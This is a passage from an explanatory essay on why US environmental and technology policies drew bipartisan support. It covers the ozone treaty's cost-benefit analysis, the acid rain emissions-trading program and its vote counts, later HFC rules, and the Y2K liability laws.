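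Congress had pushed in the same direction. Earlier in 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek a freeze, a prompt and automatic cut of at least 50 percent, and eventually the virtual elimination of these chemicals. Even if both opponents came from the same party, the gap between the parties' support was less than 8 points. The resolution was nonbinding, so it was an easy vote. The vote to ratify the treaty on March 14, 1988 had legal consequences, and Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* records it as 83–0, with no gap between the parties.

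### A benefit-cost ratio of 100 to 1

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called an analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers a "major break" in the dispute. The economists were unlikely allies. In their talking points for the June 18 meeting, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), they said they had begun as skeptics and complained that environmentalists had too often cried wolf.

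Thomas Moore, one of the council's three members, compared the costs and benefits of a freeze and a 20 percent cut in *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a one-page memo dated May 15. He started from EPA's estimate that these steps would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States, among people then alive and those born through 2075. Moore valued these lives at $1,328 billion, or about $1.3 million each, after adjusting for how far in the future many of the deaths lay. He put the cost at no more than $13 billion, about one-hundredth of that value.

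A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. Moore thought this cut was justified too, but wrote that its ratio was much smaller and gave no figure for its cost. He also noted that another review would come first. The famous ratio therefore applied to the part of the treaty that most of the cabinet already accepted. The economists also supported State and EPA on the further cut, which divided the cabinet, but much less strongly.

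The estimate was low in that it left out cataracts, nonfatal cancers and crop damage, but high in that it assumed people would not change their behavior over more than a century, for example by spending less time in the sun.

It also depended on the discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. If preventing a death today is worth *V*, preventing one in *t* years is worth

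*V* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the discount rate. This made a great difference for ozone because most of the costs would come early and many of the benefits would come late. Suppose that every death prevented is 80 years away. At a rate of 2 percent, each one counts for about 21 percent of *V*. At 7 percent, it counts for less than half of 1 percent. If the costs all fall today, a ratio of 100 to 1 at the lower rate becomes about 2 to 1 at the higher one. The first cuts would still be worth making in this invented case, but a further cut with a much smaller ratio might not be.

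The economist Stephen DeCanio has argued that choosing the discount rate was an ethical decision and that officials knew it. His *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) explains that they adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, and that any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits then overwhelmingly favored regulation. DeCanio's *Is Economics the Wrong Language for Addressing Climate Policy?* explains why economics alone can't settle the choice. Economists often defend a policy by showing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but people in the future can't compensate people in the present. Someone has to decide how much each generation's welfare counts. The Reagan administration's economists gave future Americans a great deal of weight, and Hodel would have had a stronger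 case if they had given them less.

### Was the treaty simply a good bargain?

Sunstein thinks the United States backed the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain far more than it would pay, and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because it expected the reverse. EPA estimated that Montreal would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, and that the benefits would be $1,373 billion even if no other country joined. For Kyoto, Sunstein relies on an influential study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the likely cost to the United States at $325 billion. Their estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Prominent analyses found that Kyoto would cost the country more than it gained.

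Sunstein argues that a rough sense of the numbers in these tables reached senators through the public, the press and industry. He doesn't claim that senators studied the tables themselves. His argument is plausible, since Moore's memo was internal and the Senate voted for deep cuts anyway.

However, the comparison explains why the United States accepted one treaty and refused the other, not why the parties agreed. In July 1997, before the final Kyoto negotiations, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones. The party gap was zero, as it had been for Montreal. The high cost of the climate treaty united the parties against it, just as the low cost of the ozone treaty had helped unite them behind it. The Senate began to split on climate only when a substantial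 number of members were willing to accept the cost. In 2003, 43 senators voted to cap greenhouse gas emissions and 55 voted against.

### DuPont's change of mind

Hodel's side also lacked the support of DuPont, which it might have expected to have. In September 1986, DuPont announced that it supported international limits on CFCs, as the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy had already done. DuPont attributed its decision to the science. That June, two of its scientists had modeled the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

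Maxwell and Briscoe believe that profit mattered at least as much. For more than a decade after the aerosol ban, CFC prices did not rise in real terms, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. Its chemists had already identified substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much, and few other companies had the skill and capital to make them. But nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs were available, so there would be a market for them only if governments restricted CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between environmentalists and companies coalitions of "the green and the greedy." Customers had little reason to resist, because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

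This explains why industry didn't fight the treaty, but it explains less well why the treaty was so strict. DuPont wanted to limit production, not cut it immediately, and would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. It accepted the 50 percent cut as better than the alternatives. It did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until late March 1988, after the Senate had ratified the treaty and days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont's plan did not work out perfectly either. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its substitutes, Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs, and environmental groups persuaded Congress to restrict some of the substitutes too.

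### The threat of American rules without a treaty

DuPont also feared what would happen without a treaty, and so did the White House. The 1977 law, still in force, let EPA act before the science was certain. The Domestic Policy Council and the economists warned Reagan that if the talks failed, Congress or the courts might force the United States to cut CFCs alone. American companies would then pay for cuts while foreign competitors carried on as before, and the ozone layer would still thin.

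The threat of domestic rules gave officials who disliked regulation a reason to support the treaty. If they expected such rules anyway, a treaty that put the same rules on Europe and Japan was better for American business than domestic rules alone. The threat was also part of the reason that DuPont changed its position and that Shultz could present a strong treaty as a defense of American industry. It worked only because an earlier Congress had passed a law that the administration had failed to undo.

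### A hole in the sky

People could easily imagine the harm from ozone loss. Skin cancer is familiar and frightening, and Sunstein suggests its link with sunbathing made the danger feel close. The picture of a hole in the earth's protective shield was far more striking than a chart of slowly falling ozone levels. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole set off the political response before scientists had established what caused it.

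Militello says that the ozone hole's importance has been overestimated and that its discovery had a negligible effect on the negotiations. The order of events partly supports him. Americans gave up aerosols ten years before anyone knew of the hole, and the United States had been asking for international controls since 1983. Europeans saw the same pictures in 1985, yet the European Community still wanted only a freeze in 1987. Such a vivid harm probably made it harder for American politicians to oppose the treaty, but it did not lead to the same policy in countries where producers expected to lose.

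### Reagan's own part

Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and some scholars have wondered whether this affected his decision, but no document shows that it did. Benedick gave more credit to Shultz, who had great influence with the president. The National Security Archive also points to the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran. Congress was holding daily hearings on it that June, and the conservatives in the administration were weak.

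Whatever his reasons, Reagan kept the dispute out of public view. The White House chose not to announce that he had overruled members of his cabinet, and it told its negotiators to report through classified channels. Republican voters therefore got no cue that the treaty was a defeat for conservatives. After the Senate voted, they heard the most popular conservative in the country praise it. In *Statement on Signing the Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, Reagan (1988) called the treaty "a monumental achievement."

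The treaty would probably have been weaker without Reagan's support, because only two agencies wanted the automatic 30 percent cut and he sided with them. His support mattered less for agreement between Republicans and Democrats, because the Senate had voted 80–2 for cuts of at least 50 percent before he decided.

### Conservative objections after Montreal

The treaty's members went further in 1990, agreeing to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995. As the date approached, some conservatives attacked the policy. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a study from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that the phaseout would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade in refrigeration and air conditioning alone. This is several times the government's figures from the 1980s, but those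 were for a slower, partial cut. Even the highest estimate is less than a tenth of the benefits Moore had calculated for the first steps.

Supporters of Kyoto often cited the Montreal ozone treaty as proof that governments could prevent an environmental crisis at little cost. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, Lieberman disputed both this account of Montreal and the treaty's value as a model for climate policy. He had a point about climate policy. Maxwell and Briscoe, who admire the treaty, also doubted that it was a good model, because the costs of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on particular industries. Lieberman's doubts about Montreal itself have held up less well. Sunstein reports that new technology made the phaseout cheaper than expected and that concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals have been falling since 1994.

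After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, Republican Representatives Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills to repeal or delay the phaseout. In September 1995, a House subcommittee under Dana Rohrabacher held a hearing that gave skeptics of ozone science a prominent platform. The next month, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Neither bill became law, and CFC production for most uses ended on schedule. Manufacturers had already paid for the change by then, so repeal offered them little. Agreement on ozone was not automatic. Some Republican leaders tried to make it a party issue, but too few others joined them.

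### From ozone to climate

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. The amendment made the protocol, which both parties had supported for nearly thirty years, a climate treaty as well.

In December 2020, before the Senate considered the amendment, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The act also stopped states from adding new rules on certain uses for at least five years, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2026). President Trump signed it into law as part of a year-end spending package, so there was no separate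 final vote to calculate a party gap from. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, attributes the unusual support from both parties to geography, because companies that make alternatives to HFCs are scattered across the country and senators from both parties had local jobs to protect.

The September 2022 vote on the Kigali Amendment is a better measure. The Congressional Record gives the result as 69–27, with Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Patrick Leahy and Republicans Mike Crapo and James Risch absent. Published counts of the Republicans in favor differ, but all 48 members of the Democratic caucus who were present voted yes, so the other 21 yes votes came from the 48 Republicans present. The gap between the parties was 56 points, compared with zero in 1988. The amendment still needed Republican votes, because approval required 64 of the 96 senators voting.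 Support from 21 Republicans for a limit on greenhouse gases was remarkable in 2022, but the other 27 opposed an extension of a treaty that no Republican senator had voted against under Reagan.

The second Trump administration has kept the phasedown that the AIM Act requires but loosened the rules for particular products. A rule it finalized on May 21, 2026, raises the limit for refrigerants in new supermarket systems from 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide to 1,400 times until 2032. The rule also lets contractors install older air conditioners until stocks run out. EPA's fact sheet *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) estimates that the changes will save $976 million by 2050.

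Grocers gain from the delay, but many manufacturers oppose it. According to Chemnick, EPA fully counted the savings from buying cheaper equipment but did not quantify the losses of American firms that had invested in alternatives. One of them, HillPhoenix, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for the original deadlines. Its representative argued that the delay would raise prices, since stores would keep needing refrigerants that the law makes scarcer each year. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which DuPont helped found under another name to fight CFC rules, complained that EPA was rewarding foreign companies that had not invested.

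In June, associations of equipment distributors and contractors, including HARDI, announced a court challenge to parts of the rule (HARDI, 2026). Several state attorneys general and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then filed their own suits (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that Vice President JD Vance visited in 2025, is suing because it thinks EPA did not loosen the rules enough, McKenna reported in November (2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

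## Did emissions trading unite the parties on acid rain?

Congress considered many bills against acid rain in the 1980s and passed none, although the cause had supporters in both parties. In 1990 it passed a broader clean air law that included a program letting power companies buy and sell permits to pollute, and about nine in ten members of each party voted for it. That vote doesn't show that the permits united the parties, because neither chamber voted on them separately. In 2009, a similar plan for carbon dioxide split the House nearly along party lines.

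### A quarrel between regions

Acid rain forms when sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air to make sulfuric and nitric acids, which can fall hundreds of miles from their source. Most American sulfur dioxide came from coal-fired power plants, and earlier policy had made the problem worse. To meet local air standards set in the 1970s, utilities built more than 400 tall smokestacks (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). The stacks cleaned the air nearby by sending the pollution to other states. Congress had also set strict limits on new plants but regulated old ones lightly, which gave utilities a reason to keep the old ones running.

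Many of those old plants stood in the Midwest and Appalachia. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) calculate in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* that in the mid-1980s power plants emitted 1,030 pounds of sulfur dioxide per resident in West Virginia and 426 in Ohio, but only 45 in New York and less than 1 in Vermont. The Northeast and Canada lay downwind and wanted cuts. Midwesterners would have paid for them in their electricity bills, and miners of high-sulfur coal would have lost work if utilities switched to cleaner coal.

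One possible compromise was a national electricity tax to share the cost. Western states opposed it, since plants in many of them already burned low-sulfur coal. They also opposed any new requirement to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from a plant's exhaust. In 1977 Congress had in effect required scrubbers on every new coal plant, even one that burned low-sulfur coal. That requirement protected eastern miners at the expense of western customers.

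Two of the most powerful people blocking acid rain bills were Democrats. John Dingell of Michigan, who became chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 1981, feared that any bill to amend the Clean Air Act would also tighten emission standards for cars. Robert Byrd of West Virginia led the Senate's Democrats and defended his state's coal industry. President Reagan, who disliked environmental regulation generally, also opposed the bills.

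### What changed in 1989

George H. W. Bush had promised in the 1988 campaign to be "the Environmental President" and to look to the marketplace for solutions. As he prepared to take office, George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as majority leader. The share of Americans who agreed that environmental improvements must continue "regardless of cost" had risen from 45 percent in 1981 to 80 percent by 1989. The number of miners in the East fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990.

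The idea of tradable permits reached the new administration from several sources. Senators Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, had sponsored Project 88, a study of ways to use markets to protect the environment. Its 1988 report recommended tradable permits for acid rain. The Environmental Defense Fund circulated its own trading plan that year. Bush's advisers worried about whether the group's plan would work and how deep its cuts were, but they hoped the group's support would blunt attacks from other environmentalists, some of whom objected to any trade in "rights to pollute."

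Bush sent Congress a bill in July 1989. Dingell himself introduced it in the House with 146 cosponsors, according to an EPA chronology (1990).

Much of the standard history of the program comes from people who helped create it. Stavins directed Project 88, and Schmalensee worked on Bush's proposal and negotiated with the Senate over it. Their figures are careful, but they had reason to think well of the idea.

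### How the program worked

The law aimed to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. To do this, it capped power plant emissions at about 9 million tons a year. EPA issued permits called allowances, each good for one ton, and gave nearly all of them to power plants for free. After each year ended, a plant had to hand in enough allowances to cover what it had emitted.

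A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell the spare allowances or bank them for a later year. A plant that emitted more had to buy some. Anyone could trade, and some environmentalists bought allowances to keep utilities from using them. The law required plants to install equipment that measured their emissions continuously. Nearly all utilities complied. Those that came up short paid $2,000 for each excess ton, far more than an allowance usually cost, and had to make further cuts later.

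The program was phased in over two stages. From 1995 to 1999 it covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, almost all east of the Mississippi. In 2000 it expanded to about 3,200 units, covering nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States, and the national cap took effect.

Past fuel use largely determined how many allowances a plant received. Let *H* be the heat content of the fuel it burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987, in millions of British thermal units, and let *R* be a standard emission rate, in pounds of sulfur dioxide per million units. The basic annual allocation, in tons, was

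*R* × *H* / 2,000

For the dirtiest plants, *R* was 2.5 in the first phase and 1.2 in the second. Suppose such a plant had an *H* of 40 million and emitted 4 pounds per million units, or 80,000 tons a year. It would get 50,000 allowances a year from 1995 and 24,000 from 2000.

### An example with two plants

Trading saves money when cutting emissions costs some plants more than others. Suppose plants A and B each emit 20,000 tons and each receive 12,000 allowances, so together they must cut 16,000 tons. Plant A can cut its emissions for $150 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B would have to spend $500 a ton. Without trading, each plant must cut 8,000 tons. With trading, A makes the whole cut and sells 8,000 allowances to B for, say, $250 each.

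| | Plant A | Plant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | $1.2 million | $4.0 million | $5.2 million |
| Cost of cuts with trading | $2.4 million | $0 | $2.4 million |
| Payment for allowances | Receives $2.0 million | Pays $2.0 million | $0 |
| Final cost with trading | $0.4 million | $2.0 million | $2.4 million |

Both plants gain from the trade, and total emissions stay the same. The saving is the number of tons traded times the difference in cost per ton, or 8,000 × ($500 − $150) = $2.8 million. If both plants had the same costs, trading would save nothing. At real plants, each further ton costs more to cut, so they trade only until their costs for the next ton are about equal.

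Suppose Congress moves 2,000 of A's allowances to B. Plant A still makes all the cuts, because cutting emissions there still costs less, but it has only 6,000 allowances to sell. Plant B is $500,000 better off and A is $500,000 worse off, while total emissions and total cost stay the same. Congress could therefore use allowances to do favors without weakening the cap or, in theory, making the program more expensive.

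### How Congress handed out the allowances

The allowances gave Congress many favors to hand out, since people expected them to be worth about $5 billion a year once the program was fully running. Joskow and Schmalensee count about 30 provisions on how to divide them in the second phase, some written so narrowly that they helped a single utility. Quentin Burdick of North Dakota, who chaired the Senate environment committee, got extra allowances for his state's plants. Florida, which had close elections coming, got several provisions. Republican leaders insisted on at least one of them so that Senator Connie Mack could claim some credit, as his Democratic colleague Bob Graham could.

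The coal states received two main concessions. Utilities that installed scrubbers could share 3.5 million bonus allowances, which helped preserve the market for high-sulfur coal. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio also got 200,000 extra allowances a year in the first phase, worth $40 million at the then expected price of $200 each.

To stop these favors from breaking the cap, negotiators added a rule, nicknamed the ratchet, that scaled down nearly everyone's second-phase allocation to fit a fixed total. EPA calculated in 1992 that the ratchet took away 9.6 percent of the allowances, when most participants had expected less than 5 percent.

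It is hard to tell how many votes the favors won. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, where earlier bills had failed, approved this one 42–1 after a compromise on Midwestern costs, according to the Roanoke Times' *Clean Air Bill Gets OK*. Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes between the final allocation and simpler ones, and found that the final one would probably have won. But the states that mined and burned high-sulfur coal got fewer allowances than the simpler rules would have given them. The bonus for Illinois, Indiana and Ohio came after both chambers had passed their own bills, and it made no visible difference to the totals. The House first voted 401–21 and the Senate 89–11, and in October they passed the final version 401–25 and 89–10.

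### The votes of 1990

When the Senate first passed the bill, Republicans voted 39–6 in favor and Democrats 50–5, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55*. The share in favor was 4 points higher among Democrats. In the House, 87 percent of Republicans and 96 percent of Democrats supported the bill, a gap of 9 points.

The five Democratic senators who voted no came from West Virginia, Illinois or Ohio, while the six Republicans came from Idaho, Utah, Wyoming, Oklahoma and North Carolina. Wyoming's low-sulfur coal producers stood to gain from the law. Region explains the Democratic opposition well, but a general dislike of regulation is a better guess for the Republicans.

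The closest fight came a few days before the Senate passed the bill. Byrd proposed $500 million in benefits and retraining for miners who lost their jobs because of the bill. Bush's aides threatened a veto, and Bush telephoned nine senators. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) reports that Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, switched sides during the roll call after Bush's chief of staff guaranteed a veto if Byrd won. Byrd lost 50–49, with support from 38 of the 54 Democrats who voted and 11 of the 45 Republicans. The gap between the parties was 46 points, more than ten times the gap on the bill itself.

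Even this vote was partly regional, because nearly every Republican from a Midwestern or Appalachian coal state sided with Byrd. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that a few other Republicans joined them hoping Bush would have to veto the whole bill. Still, the parties disagreed more about compensating workers than about cutting pollution.

The House later voted 274–146 to add a cheaper program of aid for workers in any industry who lost jobs because of the law (Voteview, *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 490*). The law Bush signed authorized $250 million for a version of that program. By May 1995 the government had spent less than $29 million.

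### Cheaper than expected, with help from the railroads

Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, even though they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million in 2010.

The cuts also cost much less than forecasters had predicted. If about 9 million allowances were worth $5 billion a year, each would cost roughly $550. They sold for $273 at EPA's 2004 auction. Later studies estimated the program's total cost at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year.

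Part of the reason was railroad deregulation, which had nothing to do with environmental policy. In 1976 and 1980 Congress let railroads set their own freight rates. By 1993 the average rate for carrying low-sulfur coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to Midwestern power plants had fallen by more than half. Some utilities would have switched to this coal even without an acid rain law. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that deregulation accounted for about one-third of the emission cuts in the early years and the trading program for the other two-thirds. They also credit deregulation with a significant share of the cost savings, but give no figure.

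Estimates of how much the program saved compared with conventional rules range from 15 to 90 percent, partly because there were many possible conventional rules. Requiring scrubbers on every plant would have been very expensive, but a simple limit on each plant's emissions would have let utilities use cheap western coal, as trading did, so trading would have saved less by comparison.

The benefits were also a surprise. When Congress passed the law, some studies projected benefits about equal to its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 percent of them from better human health. Sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that people inhale, and most of the evidence that these particles are deadly appeared after 1990. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had hoped. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the acid rain program did not look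 like an extraordinary bargain when Congress voted on it.

### Did the market remedy cause the agreement?

William Reilly, EPA's administrator at the time, said when Bush signed the law that its market features had helped the president break the "logjam" on clean air. There is good evidence that emissions trading helped win Bush's own support. He had threatened to veto an early Senate committee bill because it cost too much, and trading was a way to cut emissions substantially for less money. It also let a Republican president support a major environmental law on Republican terms, and his administration adopted the idea with little resistance.

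The case that trading united Republicans and Democrats in Congress is weaker. Acid rain was only one part of the 1990 law, which also dealt with smog and toxic chemicals, often through conventional regulation. In his statement on the House vote (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), Bush praised a requirement to use the best technology to reduce toxic emissions. The administration expected the whole Senate bill to cost $20 billion a year, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990). Large majorities of both parties voted for the whole package, so they were evidently willing to accept expensive rules that had little to do with markets.

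The effect of emissions trading is also hard to isolate because it entered the debate just as Reagan left the White House and Byrd gave up the majority leadership. Either departure might have been enough to unblock a conventional bill, and we can't know what would have happened in 1989 under Bush and Mitchell without the Environmental Defense Fund's plan.

My best reading of this evidence would be too neat if it gave trading no role at all.

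Trading probably made deep cuts acceptable to Bush, and the allowances gave negotiators something to bargain with. But both parties were willing to act on acid rain before the trading plan existed, and the main obstacle had been a conflict between regions.

### From acid rain to carbon

Republican administrations used emissions trading before the acid rain program and for years afterward. Reagan's EPA let refiners trade credits while it phased out leaded gasoline, and the trading saved about $250 million a year. George H. W. Bush's administration urged other countries to adopt trading for carbon dioxide, and in 2005 George W. Bush's EPA used it in a rule to cut sulfur dioxide much further. In 2007 John McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, the leading candidates for president, all supported a cap-and-trade system for carbon dioxide.

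In June 2009 the House voted 219–212 to pass a bill creating an emissions trading system, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman–Markey after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Eighty-three percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans voted for it. Conservative Republicans and some coal-state Democrats called it "cap-and-tax." The Senate gave up on a companion bill in July 2010.

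Schmalensee and Stavins find it ironic that conservatives attacked emissions trading, a policy that Republican administrations had developed. They think many members of Congress actually objected to the cost of climate policy or doubted the threat, but found it more effective to attack emissions trading. They see the reversal as part of a longer drift between the two parties, which primaries, safe districts and like-minded people living in the same places may have helped cause. McCain, for example, moved to the right in 2010 when he faced a primary challenge.

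That drift helps explain why the 2009 vote was so partisan, but carbon was also a harder problem. Utilities could cut sulfur dioxide by buying different coal or installing scrubbers. Trading could lower the cost of cutting carbon dioxide, but utilities had no comparably cheap way to do it. Waxman–Markey also covered most of the economy. Obama's first budget had proposed auctioning every allowance, which made the "tax" label easier to apply, although Waxman–Markey would have given most of them away at first.

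Carbon trading survives in some states. Eleven of them belong to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which limits carbon dioxide from power plants (Moritz, 2026, *What changes to a regional cap-and-trade program mean for CT*).

### The end of the allowance market

The sulfur dioxide market collapsed for legal reasons. The 1990 law gave EPA no power to lower the cap when scientists learned how dangerous fine particles were. George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee, so in 2005 EPA tried to lower it by regulation. Allowance prices rose above $1,200. North Carolina and others sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required each state to stop harming its neighbors' air and that unlimited trading across state lines could not guarantee this. A federal appeals court agreed in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day.

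The Obama administration's replacement rule set separate limits for each state and allowed little trading between them. Utilities then had almost no use for the old allowances, which sold for 56 cents at EPA's 2012 auction.

The Acid Rain Program remains law, but in July 2026 EPA (2026) announced that it does not apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid, including those that companies are building for data centers. The agency reasoned that the program covers only plants that sell electricity or must report to the Department of Energy as generating units. EPA met with companies including Williams, which provides gas power for Meta's data centers, before issuing the guidance, according to SEJ's *Power Co. for Meta Urged EPA to Exempt Data Center Plants* (2026). Natural gas contains little sulfur, so the exemption will probably have little effect on acid rain. Because EPA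 acted through guidance, Congress did not have to vote on the exemption.

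## Why did the Year 2000 computer problem stay out of party politics?

Almost nobody stood to gain from delaying repairs for the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. By contrast, acid rain bills failed for years partly because coal states expected to lose from them. A Democratic president and a Republican Congress pushed for Y2K repairs together, and the parties divided only over who could sue if computers failed anyway.

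### Two digits for the year

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored years as two digits. The programmers expected owners to replace the programs before the shortcut caused trouble, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, but many owners did not.

A program that stores the birth year 1934 as 34 can calculate a person's age in 1999 by subtracting 34 from 99, which correctly gives 65. In 2000 it would subtract 34 from 00 and get −34. Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican, warned the House in 1997 that such errors could affect millions of people whose federal benefits depend on their age (Congressional Record (1997)).

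Some failures came before 2000. Mark Yarsike, who owned a produce store in Warren, Michigan, bought a cash register system in 1997 for almost $100,000. It kept crashing, and there were more than 200 service calls before anyone discovered that it could not read credit cards that expired in 2000.

The repair was laborious, but it needed no new science. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide from Congress's investigative agency, told federal agencies to list their critical systems, convert the dates and test the results. Programmers could expand every year to four digits or use a shortcut called windowing, which meant choosing a pivot year and treating lower numbers as years in the 2000s. If the pivot was 30, then 29 meant 2029 and 35 meant 1935. But a system with a pivot of 40 would read 35 as 2035, so two repaired systems could still misread each other's dates. Repairs could also introduce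 new errors, so testing was essential. A common estimate of the total cost was a dollar per line of code.

### A Democratic president and a Republican Congress

Members of both parties asked President Clinton to do more. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, urged him to put an aide in charge of federal repairs. Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, asked for a Y2K "czar" in November 1997. Three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and later chose John Koskinen, a former budget official, to lead it. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalled that he may have been the only person willing to take the job.

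The council relied mostly on persuasion. It set up more than 20 working groups where federal agencies met with trade associations from industries such as electricity and banking. Industries also checked one another, because even a bank with perfect software needed working telephones.

In April 1998 the Senate created its special committee by unanimous consent, with Bennett as chairman and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice chairman. The committee could not approve legislation, but it held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), it credited the letters with helping move responsibility from technicians to top managers.

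Horn, a Republican, led a House subcommittee that graded the Democratic administration's agencies every quarter. The overall grade fell from D− in February 1998 to F in June, according to Nextgov's *Rep. Horn gives agencies 'F' for Y2K work* (1998). It rose to D in September, C+ in February 1999 and B+ in the final round, as Dat (1999) reported in *Horn issues final Y2K report cards, chastises agencies that still aren't ready*. The low grades could have started a party fight, but Horn used the agencies' own data, gave Social Security an A+, and complained that the administration was moving too slowly, not that it was doing too much. Congress also supplied $3.35 billion in emergency money.

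### The 1998 law on sharing information

Companies could save one another work by sharing test results, but they feared lawsuits if the information proved wrong. In July 1998, the administration proposed a law to protect them. Business groups and trial lawyers already wanted different versions. FindLaw's *How Safe Is The Y2K Harbor For The Good Samaritan?* reports that the trial lawyers' association supported a draft from an administration-led working group, while 55 industry groups backed a rival bill with stronger protection.

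Congress chose a Senate bill that borrowed from the industry version but weakened it. Under the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, anyone suing a company over a false statement about its Y2K repairs had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company knew the statement was false, intended to deceive or was reckless. The act also suspended antitrust rules until July 2001 for companies that cooperated on repairs. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1998) makes clear that the White House could support the act because it did not protect a company whose product failed.

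The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on September 28 and the House by voice vote on October 1, even though the trial lawyers reportedly thought the final protections went too far. Congress later passed other laws to encourage companies to share information about cyberattacks.

### The 1999 law on lawsuits

Business groups then asked for protection against lawsuits over the failures themselves. The House bill capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, and moved nearly all class actions to federal court. It also limited each defendant's liability to its share of the fault. Suppose a store loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 90 percent of the fault to a bankrupt software maker and 10 percent to the firm that installed the software. Under the usual rule of joint and several liability, the store could collect the full $100,000 from the installer. Under proportionate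 liability, the installer would pay $10,000 and the store would lose the other $90,000.

The White House threatened a veto. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1999) objected mainly that the bill would protect even companies that did nothing to help their customers, and so might discourage repairs. The House passed the bill 236–190 on May 12. ProPublica's *House Vote 128* shows that Republicans voted 208–9 in favor and Democrats voted 180–28 against, a gap of 82 percentage points in support.

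The trade-press report *Y2K update* described the vote as a fight between businesses, which gave mostly to Republicans, and trial lawyers, who gave mostly to Democrats. This fits Jochim's finding that the parties divide more when rival groups mobilize. Salon's *The millennium bug bill battle* (1999) reported that, according to House staffers, Republican leaders planned to make Clinton's opposition to the bill one of their top three issues in the 2000 elections. Time's *Y2K Problem?* reported that Clinton risked alienating friends in Silicon Valley by siding with trial lawyers and consumer groups.

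The Senate's votes show that the dispute was about liability. In March 1999 it voted 99–0 to guarantee loans to small businesses for Y2K repairs (Voteview, *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 28*). In June it voted 57–41 to set aside John Kerry's milder bill on Y2K lawsuits, which the White House supported (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00159*).

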